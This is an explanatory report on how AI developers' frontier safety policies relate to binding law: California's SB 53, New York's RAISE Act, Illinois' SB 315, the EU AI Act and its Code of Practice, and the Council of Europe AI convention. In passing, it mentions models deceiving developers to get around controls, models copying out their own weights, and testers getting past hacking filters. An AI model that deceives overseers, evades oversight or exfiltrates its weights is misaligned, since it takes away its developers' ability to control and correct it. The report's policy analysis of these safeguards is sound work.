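# How AI companies' internal safety policies relate to binding national and international standards

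## Company safety policies and the laws that now refer to them

A company safety policy describes how an AI developer tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it does to limit them. Developers began publishing these policies in 2023, when no law required them to. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and allow the state to fine developers that break their own policies. The European Union requires developers to manage risks, and a shared code spells out their duties. The first binding international convention on AI opened for signature in 2024 but is still not in force.

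The largest developers now write both voluntary safety policies and separate compliance frameworks. A voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, records what the company has chosen to do, while a compliance framework is published to satisfy the law. People disagree about how much of these company policies the law should adopt and how much it should dictate what they contain.

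### What a policy contains

The idea of company safety policies for AI came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025. The policies are broadly similar, although no two are the same.

A policy starts with a list of risks, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

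For each risk, most policies then describe a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a hypothetical policy might say that if a model can break into the network of a mid-sized company without human help in at least one attempt out of five, the developer will not release it until a filter blocks requests for such attacks and hired testers have tried for two weeks to get around the filter without success. The one-in-five success rate is the threshold, and the tested filter is the safeguard.

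The danger thresholds in company safety policies are mostly vague. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined sets one for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so someone has to judge what counts as significant. OpenAI's policy has two levels. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing danger, and the company promises safeguards before release. At "Critical", a model creates a new kind of danger, and the company promises safeguards during development. Microsoft defends qualitative wording by saying that methods of risk assessment are still young. xAI and the start-up Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but measure the danger only indirectly.

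A threshold is useful only if the test for it accurately measures what the model can do. If the developer in the example has trained its model to refuse hacking requests, a naive test will give a success rate of zero, which doesn't show what an attacker could get out of the model after removing the refusals. Seven of the twelve policies therefore commit their developers to drawing out the model's full ability during evaluation. Nine include provisions on when or how often evaluations take place.

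The filter sits between the user and the model, so it does not stop someone who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and has enough hardware to run them. Every policy except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers the security of weights. Nine policies also give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

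Someone must also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models from which the company derives its thresholds. All twelve policies address accountability, but METR describes this element as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. All twelve also provide for revisions. If the policy is purely voluntary, the developer in the example can change its threshold from one attempt in five to one in two whenever it likes.

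### From pledge to statute

Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such policies, and four more joined later. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

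California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, auditors and operators of computing clusters. It also included a "kill switch" provision for shutting down a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which centres on requiring developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

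New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill she signed in March 2026, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the first version and replaces it with a new article much closer to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which also used California's law as a model, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

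*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares nine such texts and finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. It attributes this to the same few developers, academics and advocacy groups helping to draft nearly all of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code of Practice. Laws also influence company policies. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, which was designed for compliance with the three state laws.

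The companies are more likely to comply because they had already accepted most of the duties. For the same reason, the laws may not require much that careful developers were not already doing, and CSIS regards the shared measures as a minimum that all sides could accept.

### Who has to do what, and from when

METR's comparison of the laws, updated in July 2026, gives their main terms. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's scale.

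| Law | Who is covered | Which risks | What document | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or other serious crimes, or loss of control | Public "frontier AI framework"; public report with each new model | 1 January 2026 |
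| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with a more detailed framework | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus a yearly procedural audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Developers of a model on the EU market trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; the EU's AI Office can exempt models or add smaller ones | Systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Under the Act, risk assessment and mitigation; under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model, both for the AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

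The New York date did not change during the autumn. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports, and they have until 1 January 2027 to register. In Illinois, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state from 1 January 2027, a year before they need a framework.

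The companies that the state laws cover are harder to identify. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On that count the state laws would cover only two companies, but the count is probably too low. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's calculation includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Reports on the New York portal, including The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), also name both Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that must register. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

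All of these laws apply largely regardless of where a developer is headquartered. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York. According to Mondaq, all three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. In practice, that means every major developer in the world whose models and revenue are large enough.

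The risks listed in SB 53 and the Code do not exactly match those in company policies. Automated AI research, one of the three most common risks in the policies, is not listed separately in METR's summary of either SB 53 or the Code. The Code lists harmful manipulation, but only two of the twelve policies, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, did so. The American laws set their threshold at mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, whereas the European rules on serious incidents, according to CSIS, also cover violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

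The documents also have different readers. Large developers in New York must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" their framework, a phrase that the law firm Davis Polk quotes from the Act and that also appears in SB 53. The words "comply with" allow a state to penalise a developer for breaking its own policy. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law, 2026) lets a developer black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. A developer that has signed the EU Code sends its framework to the AI Office but has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so the public may never see the framework itself.

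The state laws are similar but differ on whistleblower protections. CSIS found that California and Illinois have these protections, but that New York's legislators removed them from the RAISE Act. The list of sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no heading for them.

### Four grades of force

AI safety policies, codes, standards and statutes overlap heavily and often use the same terms, so it is easy to lose track of which ones a company must follow.

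SB 53 and the EU AI Act are statutes, so they bind developers whether or not the developers agree to them. The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but the Act contains little detail on how to do any of this.

The Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter, while Meta declined to sign the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the whole Act. If it doesn't follow a harmonised standard either, Article 55 requires it to build its own case and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

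A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It carries more legal weight than the Code because it creates a presumption of conformity, so the authorities assume that a provider following the standard complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise. Most technical standards do not have this effect, but they can still enter American law indirectly. SB 315 requires a framework to document how the developer incorporates national, international and industry-consensus best practices. This requirement obliges the developer to explain what it does with the standards, but not to follow any particular one.

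Voluntary pledges have the least binding force. They include the Seoul commitments and the scheme that the US government set up in June 2026, under which developers may give the government access to models before release. A company that breaks a pledge mainly damages its reputation.

Suppose the developer in our invented example releases a model that succeeds in one break-in out of three, above its threshold of one in five, without the promised filter. If the promise was only in a voluntary policy, the company is embarrassed. If it was in the company's framework under SB 53, California can seek a fine of up to $1 million. If the developer has also signed the EU Code, its risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. One in five is measurable, but this model has already passed it, so the developer needs a higher tier. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.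 It requires the developer to describe how it defines its thresholds but lets it choose their level.

### What "binding international standard" can mean today

There is no worldwide body of AI safety law for company policies to follow. The closest binding equivalent is EU law, which applies in 27 countries and also to developers based elsewhere once they offer a covered model on the European market. A company can avoid it by staying out of Europe, but large companies have so far found that unattractive.

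The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The treaty binds states, and the EU as a signatory in its own right, but not companies. Its duties fall on "each Party" (Council of Europe, 2024). A Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, the Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but it can choose how.

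Even if it were in force, the convention would overlap little with company safety policies. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, allows Parties to exclude national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, when developers do much of their testing for dangerous capabilities. However, Article 16 obliges Parties to require testing before first use "where appropriate".

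The convention is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect after a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still lacked four ratifications, at least three of them from members. Even if all four had arrived in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before April 2027. The EU also declared that it will apply the convention to private actors through the AI Act, so its ratification adds little or nothing to developers' existing duties.

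*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, describes this situation using the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law", meaning that the treaty is binding in form but so far serves mostly as a signal. It already has some legal effect because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments that have signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, though this is a loose restraint.

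The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes international standards for companies and other organisations, but a company has to follow one only where a law or a contract adopts it.

### Four views

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned the states against regulating it themselves. How company policies should relate to the law therefore remains unsettled, and four answers have serious support.

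One view is that each company should write its own safety policy and the state should hold the company to it, as California does under SB 53. The European approach is for a statute to set the duties and a shared code to explain how to meet them. Others hold that government should set standards for what a policy must contain and judge each policy against them, because a company can comply fully with a weak policy. A fourth view, which is closest to the Trump administration's, is that commitments should stay voluntary under a single light national rule that overrides state laws.

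## The case for enforcing the policies companies write themselves

California turned to this view after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. At the time, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, how the state should govern the most capable models instead. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report proposes a "trust but verify" approach, in which lawmakers rely on what developers know about their own models but make sure that outsiders can check what developers claim.

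The group took no position on any bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, drew on its recommendations for the second bill. In his statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, he presents the bill as a way to show that "safety does not stifle success".

### Why leave the writing to the companies

A developer trains the model, runs the tests and sees the results before anyone else, so a legislature that wrote the tests itself would have worse information. Bommasani and colleagues accept this but warn that the people who know most about a risk may also have the most reason to play it down. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The group concludes that "transparency alone is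 insufficient" and that someone independent has to check.

Supporters also argue that methods change faster than statutes. In the months after the veto, developers got much of their progress from letting models compute for longer while answering a question, and less of it from larger training runs. A law from 2024 that judged danger by the size of the training run would already have missed part of what makes a model capable. (SB 53 still uses that size to decide whom it covers.)

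Speed is a reason to keep technical rules out of statutes, but it doesn't show that companies should write them, because a legislature can also hand them to an agency or a standards body. Bommasani and colleagues themselves praise California's building code, which limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches and changes as engineering improves, and note that "homes get built every day" under it. The better reason for leaving the rules to AI companies is that the science is young. Engineers know what makes a staircase safe, whereas the working group describes current methods for evaluating AI models as "nascent and ad hoc", so an agency that had to write a detailed rule today would mostly be copying one company's guess.

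The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before they have enough evidence may write useless rules, but those that wait for it may act too late. Supporters of SB 53 hope to avoid this dilemma by making companies produce the evidence. Companies could have been disclosing much more. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI developers disclose, the average score for information on how they reduce risks was 31 percent.

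How much evidence SB 53 produces will depend on its definitions. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), AI agents attacked business and government websites this year during tests of their hacking ability. If such an attack injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that earlier drafts had a lower bar for reporting, and that fewer reports could make it harder for governments to deal with future harms.

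Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, mainly because of competition. It argued that without a legal duty, companies with increasingly powerful models could be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. If every large developer has to disclose, none gains an advantage by withholding information. Anthropic also said that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, so complying would require fairly little change. But it asked for some additions that would require more of it, including a duty to give greater detail about tests and safeguards. Much of the industry was less keen. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the July draft.

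Anthropic's argument holds for disclosure but not for the safeguards themselves, because a company that weakens its safeguards and announces the change can still comply with SB 53. The law may therefore keep competition from making companies more secretive but do little to keep it from weakening their safeguards.

In November 2026, a year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) restated the case. It calls the law a "critical first step" and says that it should not be the last. California still has to build up its pool of evaluators, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the working group's, and Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, helped write this one, so it isn't an independent assessment of the group's ideas.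 Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic.

### SB 53 clause by clause

The central duty falls on large developers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), each of them must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework
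2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards in response to those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. revising the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
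8. finding and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all of this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The word "approaches" leaves developers a lot of freedom beyond choosing their thresholds. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but if it uses no outside assessors, it could apparently just say so. For most of the other duties, the law also sets a procedure and leaves the substance to the developer.

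| Step | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Ten topics; publication; compliance | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and how much detail to give |
| Yearly review | A review at least once a year | Whether anything needs to change |
| Material change | Publication of the new text and a justification within 30 days | The change and the reasons for it |
| New or substantially modified model | A public report at or before release, with summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Whether to release the model |
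| Internal use | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The schedule, if it is reasonable; otherwise every three months |
| Critical safety incident | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | How it looks for incidents |

Under SB 53, a developer's promise becomes a legal duty once it is in the developer's published framework. The invented developer discussed earlier promised to filter hacking requests and to have hired testers attack the filter for two weeks. SB 53 does not require a filter or two weeks of testing, but if the testers stop after ten days and the company releases the model anyway, it has broken California law.

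A rival that promised only "appropriate testing" could also stop after ten days, and the state would struggle to prove a breach. SB 53 therefore gives company lawyers a reason to take the numbers out of a framework. The July draft would have made this harder because it required developers to describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail", but the final text doesn't include those words. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

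Under SB 53, a developer can easily change its promises. It needs no approval and gives no advance notice. It must publish a justification, but it doesn't have to convince any official that the justification is good. SB 53 also doesn't specify which version binds the developer between the change and its publication. The yearly review doesn't force improvements either. The statute requires an update only "as appropriate", although Singer and Phillips-Robins write that companies must update their frameworks at least once a year.

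The ban on false statements matters a great deal because the state learns most of what it knows from the companies. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is still a violation. If the invented developer announced that its filter had passed two weeks of testing when it had passed ten days, it could face one claim for breaking its framework and another for the announcement.

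The penalty under SB 53 depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a single fine would be less than 0.2 percent of that revenue and would hardly matter to any of them. The total could be much higher if a court counted every skipped test separately, but SB 53 doesn't define what one violation is. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause sets no fine for them if they don't.

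SB 53 does less to implement the "verify" half of the working group's formula than the "trust" half. It gives no official the power to inspect a model or demand raw test results. The committee that handled the July draft proposed yearly outside audits of whether developers follow their own protocols. These would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Verification now depends on incident reports, press reporting, and whistleblowers, whom the law protects if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

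### Older versions of the idea

The idea that firms should write their own rules and the state should enforce them is decades old. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite called it enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, each firm writes rules to suit its own operations. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the monitoring, and the state punishes violations. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the main advantage of self-regulation, rules that fit each firm, without letting firms decide how strict those rules should be.

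SB 53 has the first and last steps of this model but leaves out approval, so no California official reviews a framework and returns it for being too weak. Without that step, enforced self-regulation depends much more on what companies are willing to promise, so it would be a mistake to cite Ayres and Braithwaite as support for the law as it stands.

SB 53 fits better with what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called management-based regulation in a 2003 article. Under this approach, the state requires a firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them, rather than telling it which equipment to use or setting a result and leaving the method to the firm. Coglianese and Lazer argued that required planning makes most sense when firms differ so much that one rule would suit few of them, and when the state can't easily measure the result.

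The second condition clearly holds for frontier AI, since nobody can count how many catastrophes a safety policy prevented last year. The first is more doubtful because only a few companies build these models, and METR found their policies broadly similar. Their methods vary more over time than between companies, and an agency could handle that by revising its rules often enough.

The chemical industry has both voluntary and legal requirements for companies to plan how they will manage risk. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe the industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme, which requires plant managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their employees and inform the neighbours. It prescribes no technology or level of performance. They class Section 112(r) of the federal Clean Air Act, which is legally binding, as the same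 kind of strategy. AI safety policies moved from the voluntary form to the legal one within about two years.

### Evidence from factories

In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied such laws aimed at preventing pollution. Several American states require manufacturing plants to review their production processes and plan how they will prevent pollution, using goals and procedures they develop themselves. Bennear compared plants under these laws with other plants by how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, what they did to prevent pollution, and how many chemicals they reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register.

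The plants with a duty to plan reduced their releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to engage in source reduction, which means creating less of the pollutant instead of treating it afterwards. A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states started their programmes and how they designed them, and also found strong evidence of an effect on pollution.

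Both results count in favour of SB 53's design, because they suggest that a duty to plan can change what firms do even when the firms choose the plan's content. The main weakness of this evidence is that plants report their own releases, so a fall in reported pollution might partly be a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that better monitoring could push the reported figures up or down, depending on how well regulators can check them.

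The effects of such rules are harder to measure for AI. A plant releases chemicals every year, and someone can weigh them. A catastrophe of the size that SB 53 covers might never happen even if every company's policy were bad, so a decade without one would be little evidence that the policies work. Bennear could also compare plants with one another, but the three state laws reach nearly every large developer in the world, which leaves almost no control group. The incentives also differ. A factory can save money by using less of a chemical, while a developer that spends another two weeks testing a filter mostly loses time to its rivals. The pollution studies make it plausible that SB 53 will get companies to do more testing and documentation, but they give little reason to expect fewer disasters.

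### A policy that promises nothing

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks SB 53 has a more basic flaw. The group argues that a company could lawfully announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant. Even perfect enforcement of that policy would make nobody safer. The group adds that a developer that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

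The example is probably too extreme. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a company that fails to publish a compliant document can be liable for a penalty. A court could well decide that a page announcing no protocols isn't a framework. But the invented developer could instead move its threshold from one successful break-in out of five to ninety-nine out of a hundred, promise to "consider" a filter above that level, and cover the other nine topics in a paragraph each. The law doesn't clearly rule this out, so a milder form of the objection still holds.

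Defenders of SB 53 reply that a company whose policy promised nothing would be doing so in public. Journalists, customers and researchers can read the policy and compare it with those of the company's rivals, as METR has done. SB 53 also leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, and Bommasani and colleagues expect companies with suspect safety practices to be the most exposed to lawsuits. After an accident, the victims' lawyers could use an empty policy as evidence against the company.

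Publicity would probably deter a company from publishing an openly empty policy. It is less effective against a vague policy, because a reader can't tell whether one company's "significant" is stricter than another's. Publicity can also be very slow to have any effect. In the working group's history of tobacco, studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, the first required warning on American cigarette packs was a single line in 1966, and the big legal settlement came in 1998. The group warns that society has only a fraction of the time to deal with AI that it spent arguing about seat belts.

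The remaining reply is that later laws will fix what the first one left out, and lawmakers did return to the subject within a year. Illinois added yearly audits in July 2026. In September, Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators, one setting standards for the organisations that employ them and the other creating a registry. He also asked an expert group to recommend by November whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies and what counts as an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio reports that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees as a possible conflict of interest.

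These measures address only half of the problem. They help show whether a company follows its policy, but they don't stop the policy from being weak. An auditor in Illinois who examined the hypothetical developer's 99-in-100 threshold would check whether the company had applied it, and could find nothing wrong. New York moved away from substantive requirements when it repealed the original version of the RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation had held up that version as the better approach for those reasons.

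The advocacy group objects to SB 53 as a federal standard but calls it a good first step for a state. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake quickly, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree that it should. Wiener, however, said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, although he also said it was too soon to judge its effect and predicted that audits could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). If he needs a later law to complete this one, the group's argument about Congress is stronger than his.

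For now, the empty policy is hypothetical. The large developers wrote fairly substantial policies before any law required them to, and a company that suddenly dropped its own would stand out. Policies are more likely to weaken gradually. If every company trimmed its policy a little each year to match the others, comparing them would reveal nothing unusual. SB 53 helps somewhat, because companies must publicly justify each material change and outsiders can compare a policy with its earlier versions. Outsiders can object to what a company removed, but neither they nor the Attorney General can use SB 53 to make the company restore it.

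## The case for legal duties spelled out in a shared code

In the European Union, a statute requires developers to reduce severe risks, so a developer can't escape the duty by writing a weaker policy. SB 53, by contrast, mostly holds a developer to whatever it has promised. But a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is hard to plan for, because it doesn't specify which tests to run or when to stop. The EU's Code of Practice therefore describes one way of meeting the duty in enough detail to follow. A company may use another method if it can show that the method is adequate.

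Supporters of the Code like this arrangement for different reasons. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, stresses that signing spares companies paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other routes. The experts who drafted the safety chapter hope it will become a starting point for global standards, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Siméon Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, mainly wants companies to stop choosing which risks to take seriously. He had found that each company covered some risks and practices and skipped others, so none was better than the rest on every count. Campos has a stake in the matter because he founded SaferAI, which helped write G42's safety policy and works on risk modelling, a method the Code now requires.

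### How the texts fit together

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which sets out the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, has applied since 2 August 2025. Its most specific duty is to evaluate models under "standardised protocols and tools", but in 2025 the field had few protocols that everyone accepted.

Article 56 gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the job of getting codes written. Nine independent experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, drafted the safety chapter. They published three drafts, collected comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and met model developers in separate workshops. Unlike a European standards body, which has to reach consensus, the experts could keep a rule that many participants disliked. They delivered the final text on 10 July 2025,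 two months after the Act's deadline.

On 1 August 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their finding that the Code was adequate, so companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. Article 56 also lets the Commission take the stronger step of giving a code "general validity" across the EU through a separate legal act. *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, treats the Code as already having general validity, but this seems to confuse the two steps. The Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafting had failed, which gave companies a good reason to take part.

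The Code is a stopgap, since Article 55 lets developers rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper from the European think tank interface, says that standards bodies can take years to write such a text and that the Act's deadlines left no time for that. Months after publishing the Code, the Commission had not asked standards bodies to start on a standard for these duties, so the stopgap could last for years.

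### Signing does not create a presumption of conformity

Several accounts of the Code overstate the effect of signing it. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Henry Papadatos writes that companies following the Code gain a presumption of conformity. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and an article on Mondaq make the same claim. But the EU AI Act grants that presumption only for compliance with harmonised standards. Under Article 55, providers "may rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission doesn't promise a presumption on its page about the Code either.

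Suppose the invented developer from the earlier examples signs the Code and carries out every measure, but a group of students gets around its filter for hacking requests within a week. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to assume it complied until it found evidence that it didn't. Under the Code, the developer's adherence is good evidence in its favour, but the Commission can weigh it against the students' success and conclude that the safeguards were inadequate.

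For now, the difference may not matter much in practice. The Commission has announced that it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But its plan to focus its checks on the Code is only an enforcement policy, which it could change without amending the Act.

### What the Code fixes

Every signatory must assess the risks from CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, even if its own policy leaves one of them out. Most policies, including OpenAI's, left out manipulation. Automated AI research, which many companies treat as a separate risk, falls partly under loss of control. Signatories must also look for further risks. The Code's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power.

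For each risk, the company has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, then estimate its probability and severity. Campos considers this a big change, because companies had almost never published the scenarios behind their thresholds, which made the thresholds hard to criticise. His hypothetical example of an estimate is a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone misuses a company's model to kill more than a thousand people, but the Code lets companies use a label such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number.

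The company records its general approach in a framework and sends the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it. For each model, it writes a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept a shorter interim report first, and the full one up to 15 business days later, if it believes the company is acting in good faith.

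The model report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. If the invented developer tested its model on a hundred break-ins, the AI Office would see what the model did in at least five of them and could ask for more. Reading these samples is an easy way to catch a badly built test. When someone in Campos's audience asked how the regulator would know that the samples were random, he replied that companies break the law less than people expect and that repeat offenders would probably get caught.

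The Code also includes a stopping rule, which SB 53 lacks. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards, reassess the model and, where necessary, withhold or recall it.

The Code sets a minimum for security. Companies must protect their model weights against insiders, including a model that tries to copy out its own weights, and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. According to Campos, Anthropic dropped insider threats from its comparable security level ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, while Campos suspects it also found the protection harder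 to build than expected. A company that follows the Code can't drop insiders from its security goal. The security rules don't apply to a model that is weaker than one anybody can already download.

Independent outsiders must evaluate each new model in addition to the company's own tests, unless an exception applies. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and evaluators who depend on the company financially don't count as independent. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access and normally can't make them wait more than 30 business days to publish their findings. Campos hopes this will strengthen evaluators, who have had to worry that a company might stop working with them if they were too critical. But a company that searches early and still finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.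 Because the field has few evaluators, companies could use this exception often.

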